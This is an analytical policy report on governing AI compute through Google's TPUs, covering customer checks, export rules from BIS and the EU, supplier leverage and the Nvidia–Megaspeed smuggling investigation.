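Banks have long had to deal with companies that hide their owners. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury definition of a "beneficial owner" as a person who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. Suppose a company registered in Delaware wants to use 2,000 Ironwood chips in Iowa, and four holding companies each own 24% of it. None of them reaches 25%, but if one investor in Shenzhen owns all four, that investor owns 96% of the company. Google will find this out only if it traces every holding company to a person.

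At the $1.60 per chip-hour that Patel and colleagues estimate for Anthropic, those 2,000 chips would bring in about $28 million a year, enough to justify a serious investigation. A customer with 64 chips would bring in about $900,000 and probably get less attention. Google can't rely on government records either, because in March 2025 the Treasury dropped its requirement that American companies report their beneficial owners. If Google misses the investor at first, it can still act later when logins or data transfers look wrong, which a company that had sold the startup the chips could not do.

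A reseller creates a different gap, because Google's customer is real and honest about its own identity but rents the chips to others. Suppose a reseller rents 1,000 TPUs from Google. Google can see from the traffic whether the chips are running one job or ten, but not whether ten jobs belong to ten companies or to one that wants to look small. Egan and Heim proposed making the cloud company investigate the reseller's customers, and the 2024 proposal would have extended the identity checks to foreign resellers. Google could demand such checks in its contracts, but it would then depend on the reseller's checks, which it can't easily test.

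Even perfect checks on who rents chips don't identify the people who use the models running on them. A software company may rent 600 TPUs to run a chatbot, and users log in through the company's website. Google sees that the chips are serving a model and how much data leaves the data center, but only the software company knows whether a user is a student in Ohio or a weapons institute in Chengdu. Heim and colleagues' scheme excludes services that offer ready-made models. Covering them would require the companies that sell access to models to run a second set of checks on their own users.

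When a neocloud buys its own TPUs, it signs the contracts, sends the bills and monitors the power, so it has every signal in the table and Google has none. Checking who uses those TPUs is therefore no easier than checking who uses GPUs. Google's absence isn't always a loss, since checking is easy at the sites where Fluidstack runs TPUs that Anthropic bought and everyone knows who the customer is. Crux AI expects many customers, so its checks will matter much more, but it has no track record yet.

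### Privacy, and a rival as the inspector

If cloud companies monitor their customers on behalf of governments, the customers have reason to worry about who else will see the results. The EU's privacy law protects individuals far more than companies, so Heim and colleagues expect it to cause few conflicts over reporting a frontier laboratory's chip-hours. They were more doubtful about the 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign customer, and limited their own scheme to the few customers that use compute on the scale of frontier AI.

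Foreign customers may still distrust a scheme in which American cloud companies report to Washington. European judges have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because the arrangements didn't protect Europeans well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that, for customers in allied countries, the companies could report to the customer's own government, which would share information under an agreement. That would also give allies a reason to adopt similar rules.

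Commercial secrets are a more serious problem for TPUs. The traffic and power data an inspector would use to learn about a training run could also show a competitor when a rival started its next model, how much compute went into it and perhaps how it is built. Google operates Anthropic's chips and also competes with Anthropic, and the more monitoring Google has to do, the more of this data it will hold. Google would need to strictly separate the staff who check cloud customers from those who develop Gemini, and customers would have to trust that the separation works.

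Google's power to refuse service is harder to separate from its commercial interests. If the law let Google decide that a customer was too risky, Google could slow a rival by asking for more documents or suspending the rival's access to chips during an investigation. Customers who have built their software around TPUs can't leave quickly. Heim and colleagues propose formal rules on who may have compute, clear channels to regulators, and a process for appeal. Google would then apply the government's decisions with little discretion. Heim and colleagues also point out that many industries restrict how the owner of a platform may compete on it.

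Google may also be too lenient with Anthropic. Patel and colleagues estimate $42 billion for Anthropic's rented chips. Spread over five years, that is $8.4 billion a year, or almost 7% of Google Cloud's annual revenue at the rate it reported in October. Google also owns part of Anthropic, and Heim and colleagues warn that close ties between a cloud company and an AI developer give both unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Google therefore has reasons both to obstruct Anthropic and to protect it, so it is not an impartial inspector.

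### When Google is its own customer

All these checks depend on the operator and the customer being different companies, but when Google trains Gemini, it is both. Google designs the chip, runs the data center and develops the model, so nobody outside the company signs a contract, receives a bill or sees the traffic.

Google knows more about its own training runs than any cloud company knows about its customers' runs, because it also knows the code and the data. But every figure comes from the company under scrutiny. A cloud company that discovers a customer has lied about a training run can stop the run and tell the authorities, whereas a Google engineer who discovers a lie about a Gemini run has to report it to managers who want the model to succeed, or go outside the company.

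Google is one of the few companies that train frontier models, and it keeps a large share of TPUs for itself. When a laboratory rents GPUs from Microsoft or CoreWeave, at least one other company knows how many chips it is using and for how long. No other company has this information about Google's own laboratory, so its chip use is harder to check.

KYC exists to identify customers, as its defenders can point out, and Google's identity is not in doubt. It is a large American company with known data centers, and officials can question it far more easily than a startup hidden behind several holding companies. But for a frontier developer, the open questions are what it is training and whether it has followed the rules. Google's advantage as a point of control over others doesn't help answer them.

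This problem isn't unique to TPUs. Meta runs its own data centers, mostly for its own use, so it has no outside operator to check how it uses its Nvidia GPUs. But many other developers rent Nvidia chips from a separate operator instead of building their own data centers. Google never had that choice to make, because it built the TPU for itself.

Broadcom knows roughly how many chips it has supplied, and power companies know how much electricity a site uses, but neither can distinguish one Gemini run from the thousands of other jobs in the same buildings. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that governments treat companies that are both operator and developer more strictly, through whistleblower protection, direct inspections and perhaps licenses. They compare such a company to a corporation that owns its own bank, an arrangement financial regulators already supervise.

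### The duties that reach Google's runs

The 2023 executive order would have required Google to report its largest runs and clusters to the American government. Since the order was revoked, the main duties have come from Europe and American states.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model. A full Ironwood pod would pass the threshold in about five and a half days at its peak speed, or 16 days at 34% of that speed, so Gemini's largest versions are almost certainly covered. But the Act applies to models that a company puts on the European market, and it is less clear whether it would cover a model that Google trained and used only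 internally.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of these developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Google describes its safety practices to the state, but no state inspectors count the chip-hours it uses.

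The United Kingdom relies on agreements with developers. Ansari writes that its AI Security Institute tests models before release if the developer consents, and that nobody has settled how the institute would check compliance if a developer stopped cooperating.

Outside audits don't yet verify how developers use their chips. Google has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers bring in independent evaluators for some of their riskiest models. These evaluators test what a model can do, but they don't examine which chips trained it, how long the run took or whether the company left another run unreported. Ansari found that the EU, American and British approaches all depended on computing figures that developers report themselves, and that no government had its own technical means of checking them.

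Google would have to understate a flagship Gemini model's training compute by a wide margin to take it out of the EU's strictest category, and outside experts would notice, because they can estimate training compute from a model's abilities and the hardware available. An unannounced training run would be harder to detect than a false figure. No customer, cloud company or seller would have a record of it, and under present rules an official would probably learn of it only from a Google employee, if at all.

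## Whether a second supplier adds leverage

A government that cannot see what a developer does with its chips can still set conditions on who gets more of them. Leverage here means that a company refusing such a condition must do without the chips or accept something clearly worse. The claim that TPUs give governments a second point of leverage depends on the idea that conditions on Google can reach developers whom conditions on Nvidia would miss.

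A rule about Nvidia's sales doesn't affect a developer that trains only on TPUs. But if TPUs didn't exist, most such developers would use Nvidia's chips, and the rule would reach them. Extending the rule to Google therefore mostly restores the leverage governments lost when TPUs became a real alternative.

### Conditions on one supplier or on both

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Norwegian cloud company expects to gain $100 million from a cluster of Nvidia chips, $80 million from a TPU cluster and $50 million from the best alternative outside American control, after paying for the chips. The US government wants the company to admit inspectors and turn away some customers, which would cost it $30 million.

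If the condition applies to all American chips, the company accepts it, because the Nvidia cluster is still worth $70 million and the alternative is worth $50 million. The result would be the same without TPUs, since avoiding the condition still means taking the $50 million alternative. If the condition applies only to Nvidia's chips, the company switches to Google, because it can earn $80 million from TPUs without the condition. A condition on Nvidia alone would therefore have worked when Nvidia was the only supplier, but it fails once TPUs are available.

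Refusing a sale works differently. If Washington blocks the Nvidia sale, the Norwegian company loses $50 million when no TPUs are for sale, but only $20 million when it can buy them instead. Because a refusal then does less damage to an ally, the government can refuse more often.

Both effects come from how easily buyers can replace one supplier's chips with the other's. US export law sets limits based on chip performance, so its conditions normally cover both suppliers. The choice of supplier matters more for promises that one company makes voluntarily, or for a safeguard that only one company has built into its chips.

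### The factories both chips depend on

TPUs bring new companies into only one step of the supply chain, chip design. Google designs TPUs with Broadcom and MediaTek, while Nvidia designs its own GPUs. After that step, the two chips rely on largely the same suppliers.

TSMC makes the processors for both Google and Nvidia. Both companies also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Joining the processor and memory in a single package is a difficult process called advanced packaging. TSMC does much of this work, though Google and Nvidia could each move some of it to another company.

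TSMC makes both Google's and Nvidia's chips, so a condition it has to enforce applies to both companies. A second designer doesn't give governments another place to apply that condition. The same is true of memory and ASML's lithography machines. TPUs also wouldn't be a reserve in a crisis, because an earthquake or blockade that stopped TSMC's factories would stop production of both kinds of chip.

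### What a factory must assume about a chip

The US government already uses TSMC's position to control who can have advanced chips made. The US rules have to deal with customers who lie. A factory makes chips from other companies' designs, and contracts may forbid it to study a design file closely enough to work out how fast the chip will be.

BIS first told factories to treat more than 50 billion transistors together with HBM as a warning sign. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) concluded that this wasn't enough because some chips with fewer transistors still exceeded the performance thresholds. A customer could also order a chip just under the limit and have another company combine it with others in one package. BIS reported persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

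The January 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. If a factory makes a logic chip with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or anything more advanced, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. Packaging companies must presume the same. They could overcome the presumption in three ways:

- A designer that BIS has "approved" or "authorized" supplies a data sheet showing that the chip is below the performance thresholds.
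- The factory packages the chip itself, outside China and the other restricted countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list attests to the same limit.

Without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS chose transistor counts because a factory can check them. The factory multiplies the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter by the area of the chip. At 100 million per square millimeter, a 200-square-millimeter chip counts as 20 billion transistors and passes. Two of them in one package count as 40 billion and fail, so combining smaller chips doesn't get around the limit.

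In November 2026, BIS removed the two transistor-count routes for many foreign designers. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the change affects any designer that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five countries that newly need chip licenses. D:1 and D:4 are other groups of countries that face tighter US controls. Factories must check the locations of the designer and its parent separately, so the change also covers a Chinese company's design office in Germany. These designers now need approved or authorized status, and companies with a parent in China can have neither.

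One day after the rule took effect, The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC would halt some orders from Chinese customers at 16 nanometers and below unless the customers obtained US licenses. Most Chinese designers would have to use the much older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC confirmed only that it knew of the rules and would comply where they applied.

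Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that TSMC had also held back shipments for some designers outside China while it reviewed them. The article presents the 16-nanometer presumption as new, but it dates from January 2025, and in November BIS changed how many ways there are to overcome it. The pause still shows how strong a control at the factory is. Within days, one company's legal review delayed chips for designers in several countries and affected makers of phone and car chips that BIS had little reason to worry about.

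### Google's place on the approved list

The presumption hardly matters to Google, because Ironwood's published speed puts it far above the thresholds anyway. Google is affected more by another part of the November rule, which requires a factory or packaging company to get a license to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Without either status, Google would depend on BIS's permission even for TPUs going from Taiwan to Iowa.

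Alphabet, Broadcom and MediaTek are all on the list of 33 approved designers that BIS published in January 2025, so it makes no difference which of them counts as the designer of a particular TPU. Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Cerebras, which also design AI chips, are on the list too. TSMC is on the separate list of approved packaging companies. TPUs and GPUs therefore pass through the same factories under the same legal status.

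Smaller designers have a less secure position. Authorized status is temporary and open to companies headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries that cooperate with the United States on export controls. These companies give the factory details about themselves and their chips, and the factory reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every quarter. The bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to apply for full approval from April 13 to December 31, 2026. Authorized status then lasts 180 days from the application, so a company that applies on the last day has until late June 2027 to win approval. BIS expected the extra time to produce about 20 more approved designers.

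Companies from other countries don't get even this temporary status. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers of advanced chips can't qualify as authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The rule therefore protects established designers, including Google and Nvidia, from some potential competitors and gives BIS a say in who becomes the third or fourth large supplier of AI chips.

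BIS could use the approved list to put conditions on Google and Nvidia as well. It considers an applicant's compliance record and ability to prevent the misuse and diversion of computing resources, and it can later suspend or revoke a listing. In principle, BIS could tell a designer to check its customers more carefully or lose approved status.

Such a threat works only if the designer believes BIS might carry it out. If Nvidia were the only source of advanced accelerators, revoking its status would stop most American AI development, and everyone would know BIS was bluffing. A large supply of TPUs would reduce the damage and make the threat more believable, though not very believable while Nvidia dominates the market. This is the only way a second designer strengthens a control at the factory.

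### Somewhere else for allies to go

The better version of the leverage claim is therefore that a second American supplier makes it easier for the US government to block Nvidia's sales or attach conditions to them, because buyers in allied countries can turn to the other supplier. An official considering a dispute with Nvidia has less reason to fear leaving a laboratory in Tokyo or a national cloud in Paris without chips.

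Supply is the first difficulty. Google is short of TPUs, and as long as TSMC's most advanced production lines are full, TSMC can't make more TPU wafers without making fewer for GPUs. A second chip designer then changes how capacity is divided but adds little to it.

Suppose the United States refuses to let Nvidia sell 10,000 GPUs to a Japanese company. Nvidia, like Google, has more demand than it can meet, so it will sell them to someone else. The Japanese company gets TPUs only if Google gives up chips it wanted or if the buyer of those GPUs had been waiting for TPUs and leaves the queue. The second possibility is realistic if the buyer is a large laboratory that can use both kinds of chip. How much the refusal hurts the Japanese company therefore depends partly on what other customers do.

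Deliveries of TPUs outside Google's data centers have only just begun, so TPUs are a much more useful alternative for a refusal in 2028 than for one in 2026. An ally can already rent TPUs from Google Cloud, but that won't satisfy a government that wants to own the machines and keep them in its own building.

Software also limits the claim. Most of the largest laboratories with the engineers to switch to TPUs are American. The foreign buyers whom an export refusal would hurt are often universities, startups and regional clouds whose users expect CUDA. For them, the gap between a GPU and a TPU is larger than the $20 million in the Norwegian example suggests. A regional cloud also can't rewrite its customers' code. Google's work on PyTorch should narrow this gap, but a buyer needs an alternative that works when the export is refused.

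A refused buyer might also turn to Huawei, whose Ascend accelerators are the main Chinese alternative. Opponents of strict controls argue that each refusal sends money and developers to a company on which Washington can't place conditions, and helps Huawei build its own software. TPUs weaken this argument when the dispute is with Nvidia, because the buyer can stay with an American supplier. But when the US government distrusts the buyer, the law that blocks the Nvidia sale also blocks the TPU sale, and Huawei becomes relatively more attractive. The cases in which people worry most about Huawei, such as a data center in Southeast Asia with close Chinese ties, mostly involve buyers the government distrusts.

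Huawei's limited supply restricts how many buyers denied American chips it can serve. American controls keep it from using TSMC, so it depends on Chinese factories whose access to equipment is restricted, and each Ascend chip it sells abroad leaves one fewer for Chinese laboratories. China could still decide to supply a few politically important projects. The argument that these buyers would switch to Huawei is therefore plausible for particular deals but weak for most buyers, at least until Chinese factories can make many more chips.

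### The case for fewer suppliers

Compute governance relies on a concentrated supply of chips. Sastry and colleagues counted concentration among the four properties that make chips a good point of control. On that reasoning, a second supplier makes control harder, because governments have to watch another company with its own contracts, distributors and compliance staff.

A second supplier also competes for customers whose choice depends on small differences in price or convenience. A seller without rivals loses little by asking awkward questions, because an honest customer will answer them and buy anyway. When there are two sellers, the one that asks more questions may lose not only dishonest customers but also honest ones who dislike paperwork. Both sellers then have a reason to do no more than the law requires.

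More suppliers also give a dishonest customer more chances, because it needs to fool only one of them. Suppose each supplier would catch a disguised Chinese buyer 90% of the time. With one supplier, the buyer has a 10% chance of success. With two suppliers that check independently, the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and with five it is about 41%.

This calculation probably overstates the problem. Suppliers' checks aren't fully independent, because good forged documents may fool all of them, and every supplier will catch a company on a public blacklist. A supplier that reported each refusal to BIS could also help warn the others. Still, the calculation shows why adding suppliers requires stricter common rules to keep the overall risk the same. The remote-access rule sets one common minimum by requiring every seller to ask how a foreign data center checks its customers. Google and Nvidia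 can compete on service, but neither can lawfully offer to skip that question.

The argument is weakest for the steps that Google and Nvidia share. Nearly all leading accelerators depend on TSMC and one of three memory makers, however many companies design them, so BIS can ask the factories how many chips exist. BIS gave similar reasoning for making factories file the quarterly reports on authorized designers, since the few factories that can make such chips can help verify a much larger number of designers. New designers spread control over sales and customers across more companies but leave control over production about as concentrated as before.

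Concentration also has a drawback. If one company supplies nearly everyone, a government that depends on its products will hesitate to punish it. The company can then resist rules that a less important supplier would have to accept, so having only one company to regulate helps less than it appears to.

### An exemption for American companies in Malaysia

The license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil shows how hard it is to separate leverage from commercial advantage. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the first four as regular top-ten importers of AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest, and links their rise to data centers that served Chinese customers.

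American companies don't need this license, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. Suppose Google and a Malaysian neocloud each want to install 2,000 Ironwoods near Kuala Lumpur. Google can ship its chips as soon as they are ready, but the neocloud's supplier has to wait for BIS to grant a license.

A 90-day delay alone would cost the neocloud about $6.9 million in rent, or roughly 5% of what the chips would earn in five years. This assumes 2,000 chips rented at the $1.60 per chip-hour that Patel and colleagues estimate Anthropic pays, which comes to about $77,000 a day. Customers who need chips soon may also sign with Google and stay there.

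The exemption depends on the company receiving the chips and doesn't mention their brand:

| Who receives the chips in Malaysia | Nvidia GPUs | TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| A company with an American parent, such as Google, Microsoft or Oracle | No license under the five-country rule; monthly reports | The same |
| A Malaysian neocloud | License, case-by-case review | The same |

TPUs still benefit more, because Google runs most of them itself. Nvidia has no cloud of comparable size and relies partly on local neoclouds, which now need licenses, though it can still sell freely to Microsoft or Oracle for their Malaysian data centers. The license requirement hurts local neoclouds most, whichever chips they choose, including any that want to become one of Google's new TPU distributors.

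The boundary of the exemption is less clear than the table makes it look. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". The ultimate consignee is the company that receives the goods in the end. If an American laboratory rented most of a Malaysian neocloud's cluster, the neocloud's supplier might argue that the laboratory was the end user and that no license was needed. BIS has used similar reasoning against Chinese companies that are a data center's main remote users, but it is uncertain whether it would accept the argument in favor of an American company.

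The exemption gives Washington some leverage. Google has its headquarters, most of its property and its senior managers in the United States, so it will probably comply with an American order to stop serving a customer in Malaysia. BIS can also refuse licenses to local neoclouds without cutting off Malaysian researchers and companies from advanced chips, because those users can rent from American clouds. This makes a refusal less damaging, as the better version of the leverage claim predicts. But most of this leverage comes from the operator being American. Microsoft could provide the same alternative with Nvidia GPUs, so TPUs add only the extra capacity that Google can supply.

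The commercial advantage is easier to see, because American clouds can expand immediately in five markets while their local competitors wait for permission. BIS announced the rule with a commitment to promoting "the global adoption of American technology", so it had commercial as well as security aims. The advantage could also extend to more markets, because the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

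The treatment of the five looks harsher when compared with the rules for other countries. According to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026), BIS will presume approval for many license applications involving countries in Groups D:1 and D:4 that are not under an arms embargo. Applications for Malaysia get case-by-case review without that presumption. Past smuggling investigations support BIS's concern about diversion, but a Malaysian official could reply that the rule lets an American company import the same chips and rent them to the same local customers.

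One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether a foreign company could earn the exemption by accepting the same duties. If BIS mainly wanted conditions it could enforce, it could exempt any Malaysian operator that filed the monthly reports, opened its customer records to American officials and passed an inspection. The exception for approved entities in the United Arab Emirates is a precedent. A similar exception in Malaysia would shrink Google's head start and give local neoclouds a reason to cooperate with BIS that they now lack.

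## Depending on one vendor's cooperation

BIS can write license rules without asking a chip company's permission, but it needs the company's help to enforce them. The claim that TPUs reduce dependence on one vendor's cooperation is about this help. A government wants five things from a chip vendor:

- **Sales records**, including sales through server makers and distributors, so that investigators can compare what a customer bought with what it still has.
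- **Refusals**, meaning that the vendor stops selling to a suspicious customer before officials have enough evidence to act.
- **Site checks**, in which the vendor's staff visit a data center and count the chips.
- **Location software**, which lets a chip report where it is.
- **Candor about diversion**, even when the news is bad for the vendor's business.

The law can compel some cooperation. Investigators can request records, and a vendor that knowingly sells to a smuggler breaks the law. But a vendor can answer a request narrowly or late, and no US law yet requires it to build a location check into its chips. Nvidia sells most accelerators, so its record shows how much voluntary help a government can expect.

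### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told journalists at a trade show in May 2025 that export controls had failed. He said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% without stopping China from developing rival chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). Huang and other technology executives also argue that exports keep foreigners dependent on American technology and help pay for research, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026).

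The fall in market share shows that the controls hurt Nvidia's business, but not that they failed, since they were meant to reduce its sales in China. A better test would compare the computing power Chinese laboratories have with what they would have had without the controls. The argument that sales keep these laboratories dependent on Nvidia is stronger. A laboratory that builds its software around Nvidia's chips has less reason to invest in Huawei's, and Washington could later withhold supplies. But selling it those chips also gives it more computing power now.

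Nvidia also had money at stake. It had designed the H20, a weaker GPU, to comply with American rules on sales to China. When the Trump administration restricted the chip in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). Huang said nobody else would buy the chip.

In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of the much faster H200. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that officials had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies by May 2026. If every chip matched the H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, the total would equal roughly 390,000 Ironwoods. That is almost as many as Anthropic is buying outright, though some of the approved chips may not have been delivered.

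Nvidia took part in setting the conditions for these sales. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, described the process to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on December 2, 2026. According to the committee's summary, the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for comments. The Chinese companies supplied edits, and Teter joined a call with US agencies to explain their position. The summary says Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, asked him to join. It isn't clear whether the department adopted any of the changes.

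Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) summarizes Semafor's reporting on Nvidia's objections to the draft license conditions, which required sellers to know who a buyer's cloud customers were and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Teter reportedly called the requirement on cloud customers a deal-killer, and Nvidia wanted to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. At a threshold of 30,000, for example, a company could buy about 480 million TPP of H200s without vetting, more than a full Ironwood pod provides. BIS responded that agencies routinely discuss license conditions with companies. The policy it published in January kept a form of customer check by requiring applicants to list certain intended remote users.

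### Backdoors, kill switches and location software

The Chip Security Act is a bill that would require chipmakers to be able to locate their chips. In 2025 Nvidia told congressional staff that it couldn't meet this requirement. Former staff members told Semafor that Nvidia had said this would need entirely new technology, which users could easily fool. Its lobbyists also warned that tracking would create security weaknesses. One former staff member said a committee spent six months countering what Nvidia had told other congressional offices.

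In an August 2025 blog post, Nvidia's chief security officer described any backdoor or kill switch in a chip as "a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, so Nvidia needed the post to reassure Chinese buyers as well as persuade American lawmakers.

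The argument is convincing for kill switches. Anyone who stole the ability to send the shutdown command could stop computers around the world, and foreign buyers would fear that Washington might shut down theirs. The argument is much weaker for location checks, because a chip can report where it is without accepting an order to stop. Attackers could still look for flaws in the reporting software, but the risk is far smaller.

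Nvidia later undercut its own claim about feasibility. In December 2025 it presented software, optional for customers, that can help establish a chip's location. A year later, Huang told senators that Nvidia had introduced Fleet Intelligence, a technology to detect and prevent smuggling, according to Sözcü's *Çip kaçakçılığından evlilik dışı ilişkiye! Nvidia CEO'su 11 saat sorgulandı*.

Optional software mostly helps honest owners, since a smuggler won't install it. The software would be more useful if Nvidia made it a condition of sale or repair, because a missing report would then be a reason to investigate. Nvidia could do this without waiting for Congress, though it might lose customers who dislike being tracked.

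### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and developed data centers across Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect that it diverted some of the chips to China. Megaspeed denies this.

According to a joint chronology that the Justice and Commerce Departments published on November 17, 2026 (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers also inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed the company's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

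Nvidia did cooperate by refusing to sell to Megaspeed. The refusal came about 17 months before the US government restricted sales to the company, and Jensen Huang testified that Teter decided on it after some inspections of shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). But Nvidia acted after investigators had asked for its records, so the case doesn't show whether it would have refused without that request.

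The refusal also did not stop deliveries. Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* cites Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in November 2025. They were worth about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each. Nvidia maintains that it ended all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June.

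Both could be true if the chips came from other sellers. Nvidia sells many chips to server makers, which sell finished machines to cloud companies and distributors. Teter told the House committee that he may not have informed Nvidia's customers in Southeast Asia of a decision to block Megaspeed, so some may have kept supplying it. The committee's summary dates that decision to October 2025, not June. Perhaps Nvidia stopped its own sales in June and tried to stop its customers' sales in October, but the two departments' chronology mentions only June.

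Nvidia's site checks had a similar gap. Nvidia told the government that inspectors had found Megaspeed's hardware where it should be, but Bloomberg's analysis suggested that Nvidia's count had left out 50,000 chips that Megaspeed got through hardware partners. Inspectors can only compare the chips in a building with a list, so they can find every listed chip without learning that others are missing from the list. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but wouldn't disclose how many chips it found. If the 50,000 were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 67 times the limit in the November remote-access rule.

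In August 2025, Teter emailed the Commerce agents running the investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Teter told the agents Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him. Kessler told them to handle the case strictly by the rules, but some officials worried that the contact could taint it. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its investigation.

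Accounts differ on what the email changed. The joint chronology presents the transfer to the Justice Department as following the June inspection and doesn't mention the email. According to Business Today, Commerce employees had to send all requests involving Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, which people familiar with the matter called highly unusual. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* reports no evidence that Kessler ordered investigators to share information or change their findings, or that Nvidia's contact caused the transfer. Nvidia describes its contact as an attempt to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. Even by its account, the company whose records investigators needed was asking to discuss an open case with them.

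Few people outside government knew how far the Megaspeed case had gone. In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate the company (*Cotton to Lutnick*, 2025). Lutnick's department had already opened an investigation in 2024.

The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless, and Jensen Huang has testified that he gave her no sensitive information and didn't believe she was a spy. He resigned on November 12, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, according to ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*.

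The resignation exposed a dispute within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce hadn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its public blacklist. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm linked to alleged Chinese spy* quotes him as saying that the Treasury, Pentagon, State Department and US Trade Representative's office had supported the listing for months, but "Commerce has the pen". He also asked whether Nvidia had really known its client.

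The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six firms linked to it on November 23. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that the department had not blacklisted anyone since October 2025. It had also held off on more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Nvidia reinstated Huang on the day Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed. President Trump said he had "convinced" the board to bring him back.

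Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the diversion happened several sales away from Nvidia, with "our customers' customers' customer", and denied that Nvidia had ever sold restricted chips to a buyer it believed would divert them. He also testified that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating.

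Lawmakers were more worried about who had been responsible for checking. Stanciuc's *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had named Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Teter had then denied being in charge. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president for global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes Huang admitting that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics".

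In early December the criminal investigation was still open, and the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness. Megaspeed maintains that inspections by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations, and that Singapore closed its inquiry without acting against the company. No one has publicly proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. But the case has shown that Nvidia's records and refusals missed chips it sold through other companies, whether or not those chips left Southeast Asia.

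### Google's record

Google has never faced a comparable test. It has only just begun selling TPUs for use outside its own data centers, and nobody has publicly reported a diverted one. Its policy statements are the main evidence of how it would behave.

Google and Nvidia both opposed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required even the most trusted American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. In its March 2025 comments on the Trump administration's forthcoming AI Action Plan, Google supported the rule's security goals but argued that it placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. It also asked for export controls that left room for legitimate business abroad. Nvidia had criticized the rule more harshly in January, and Huang later called its withdrawal "a great reversal of a wrong policy".

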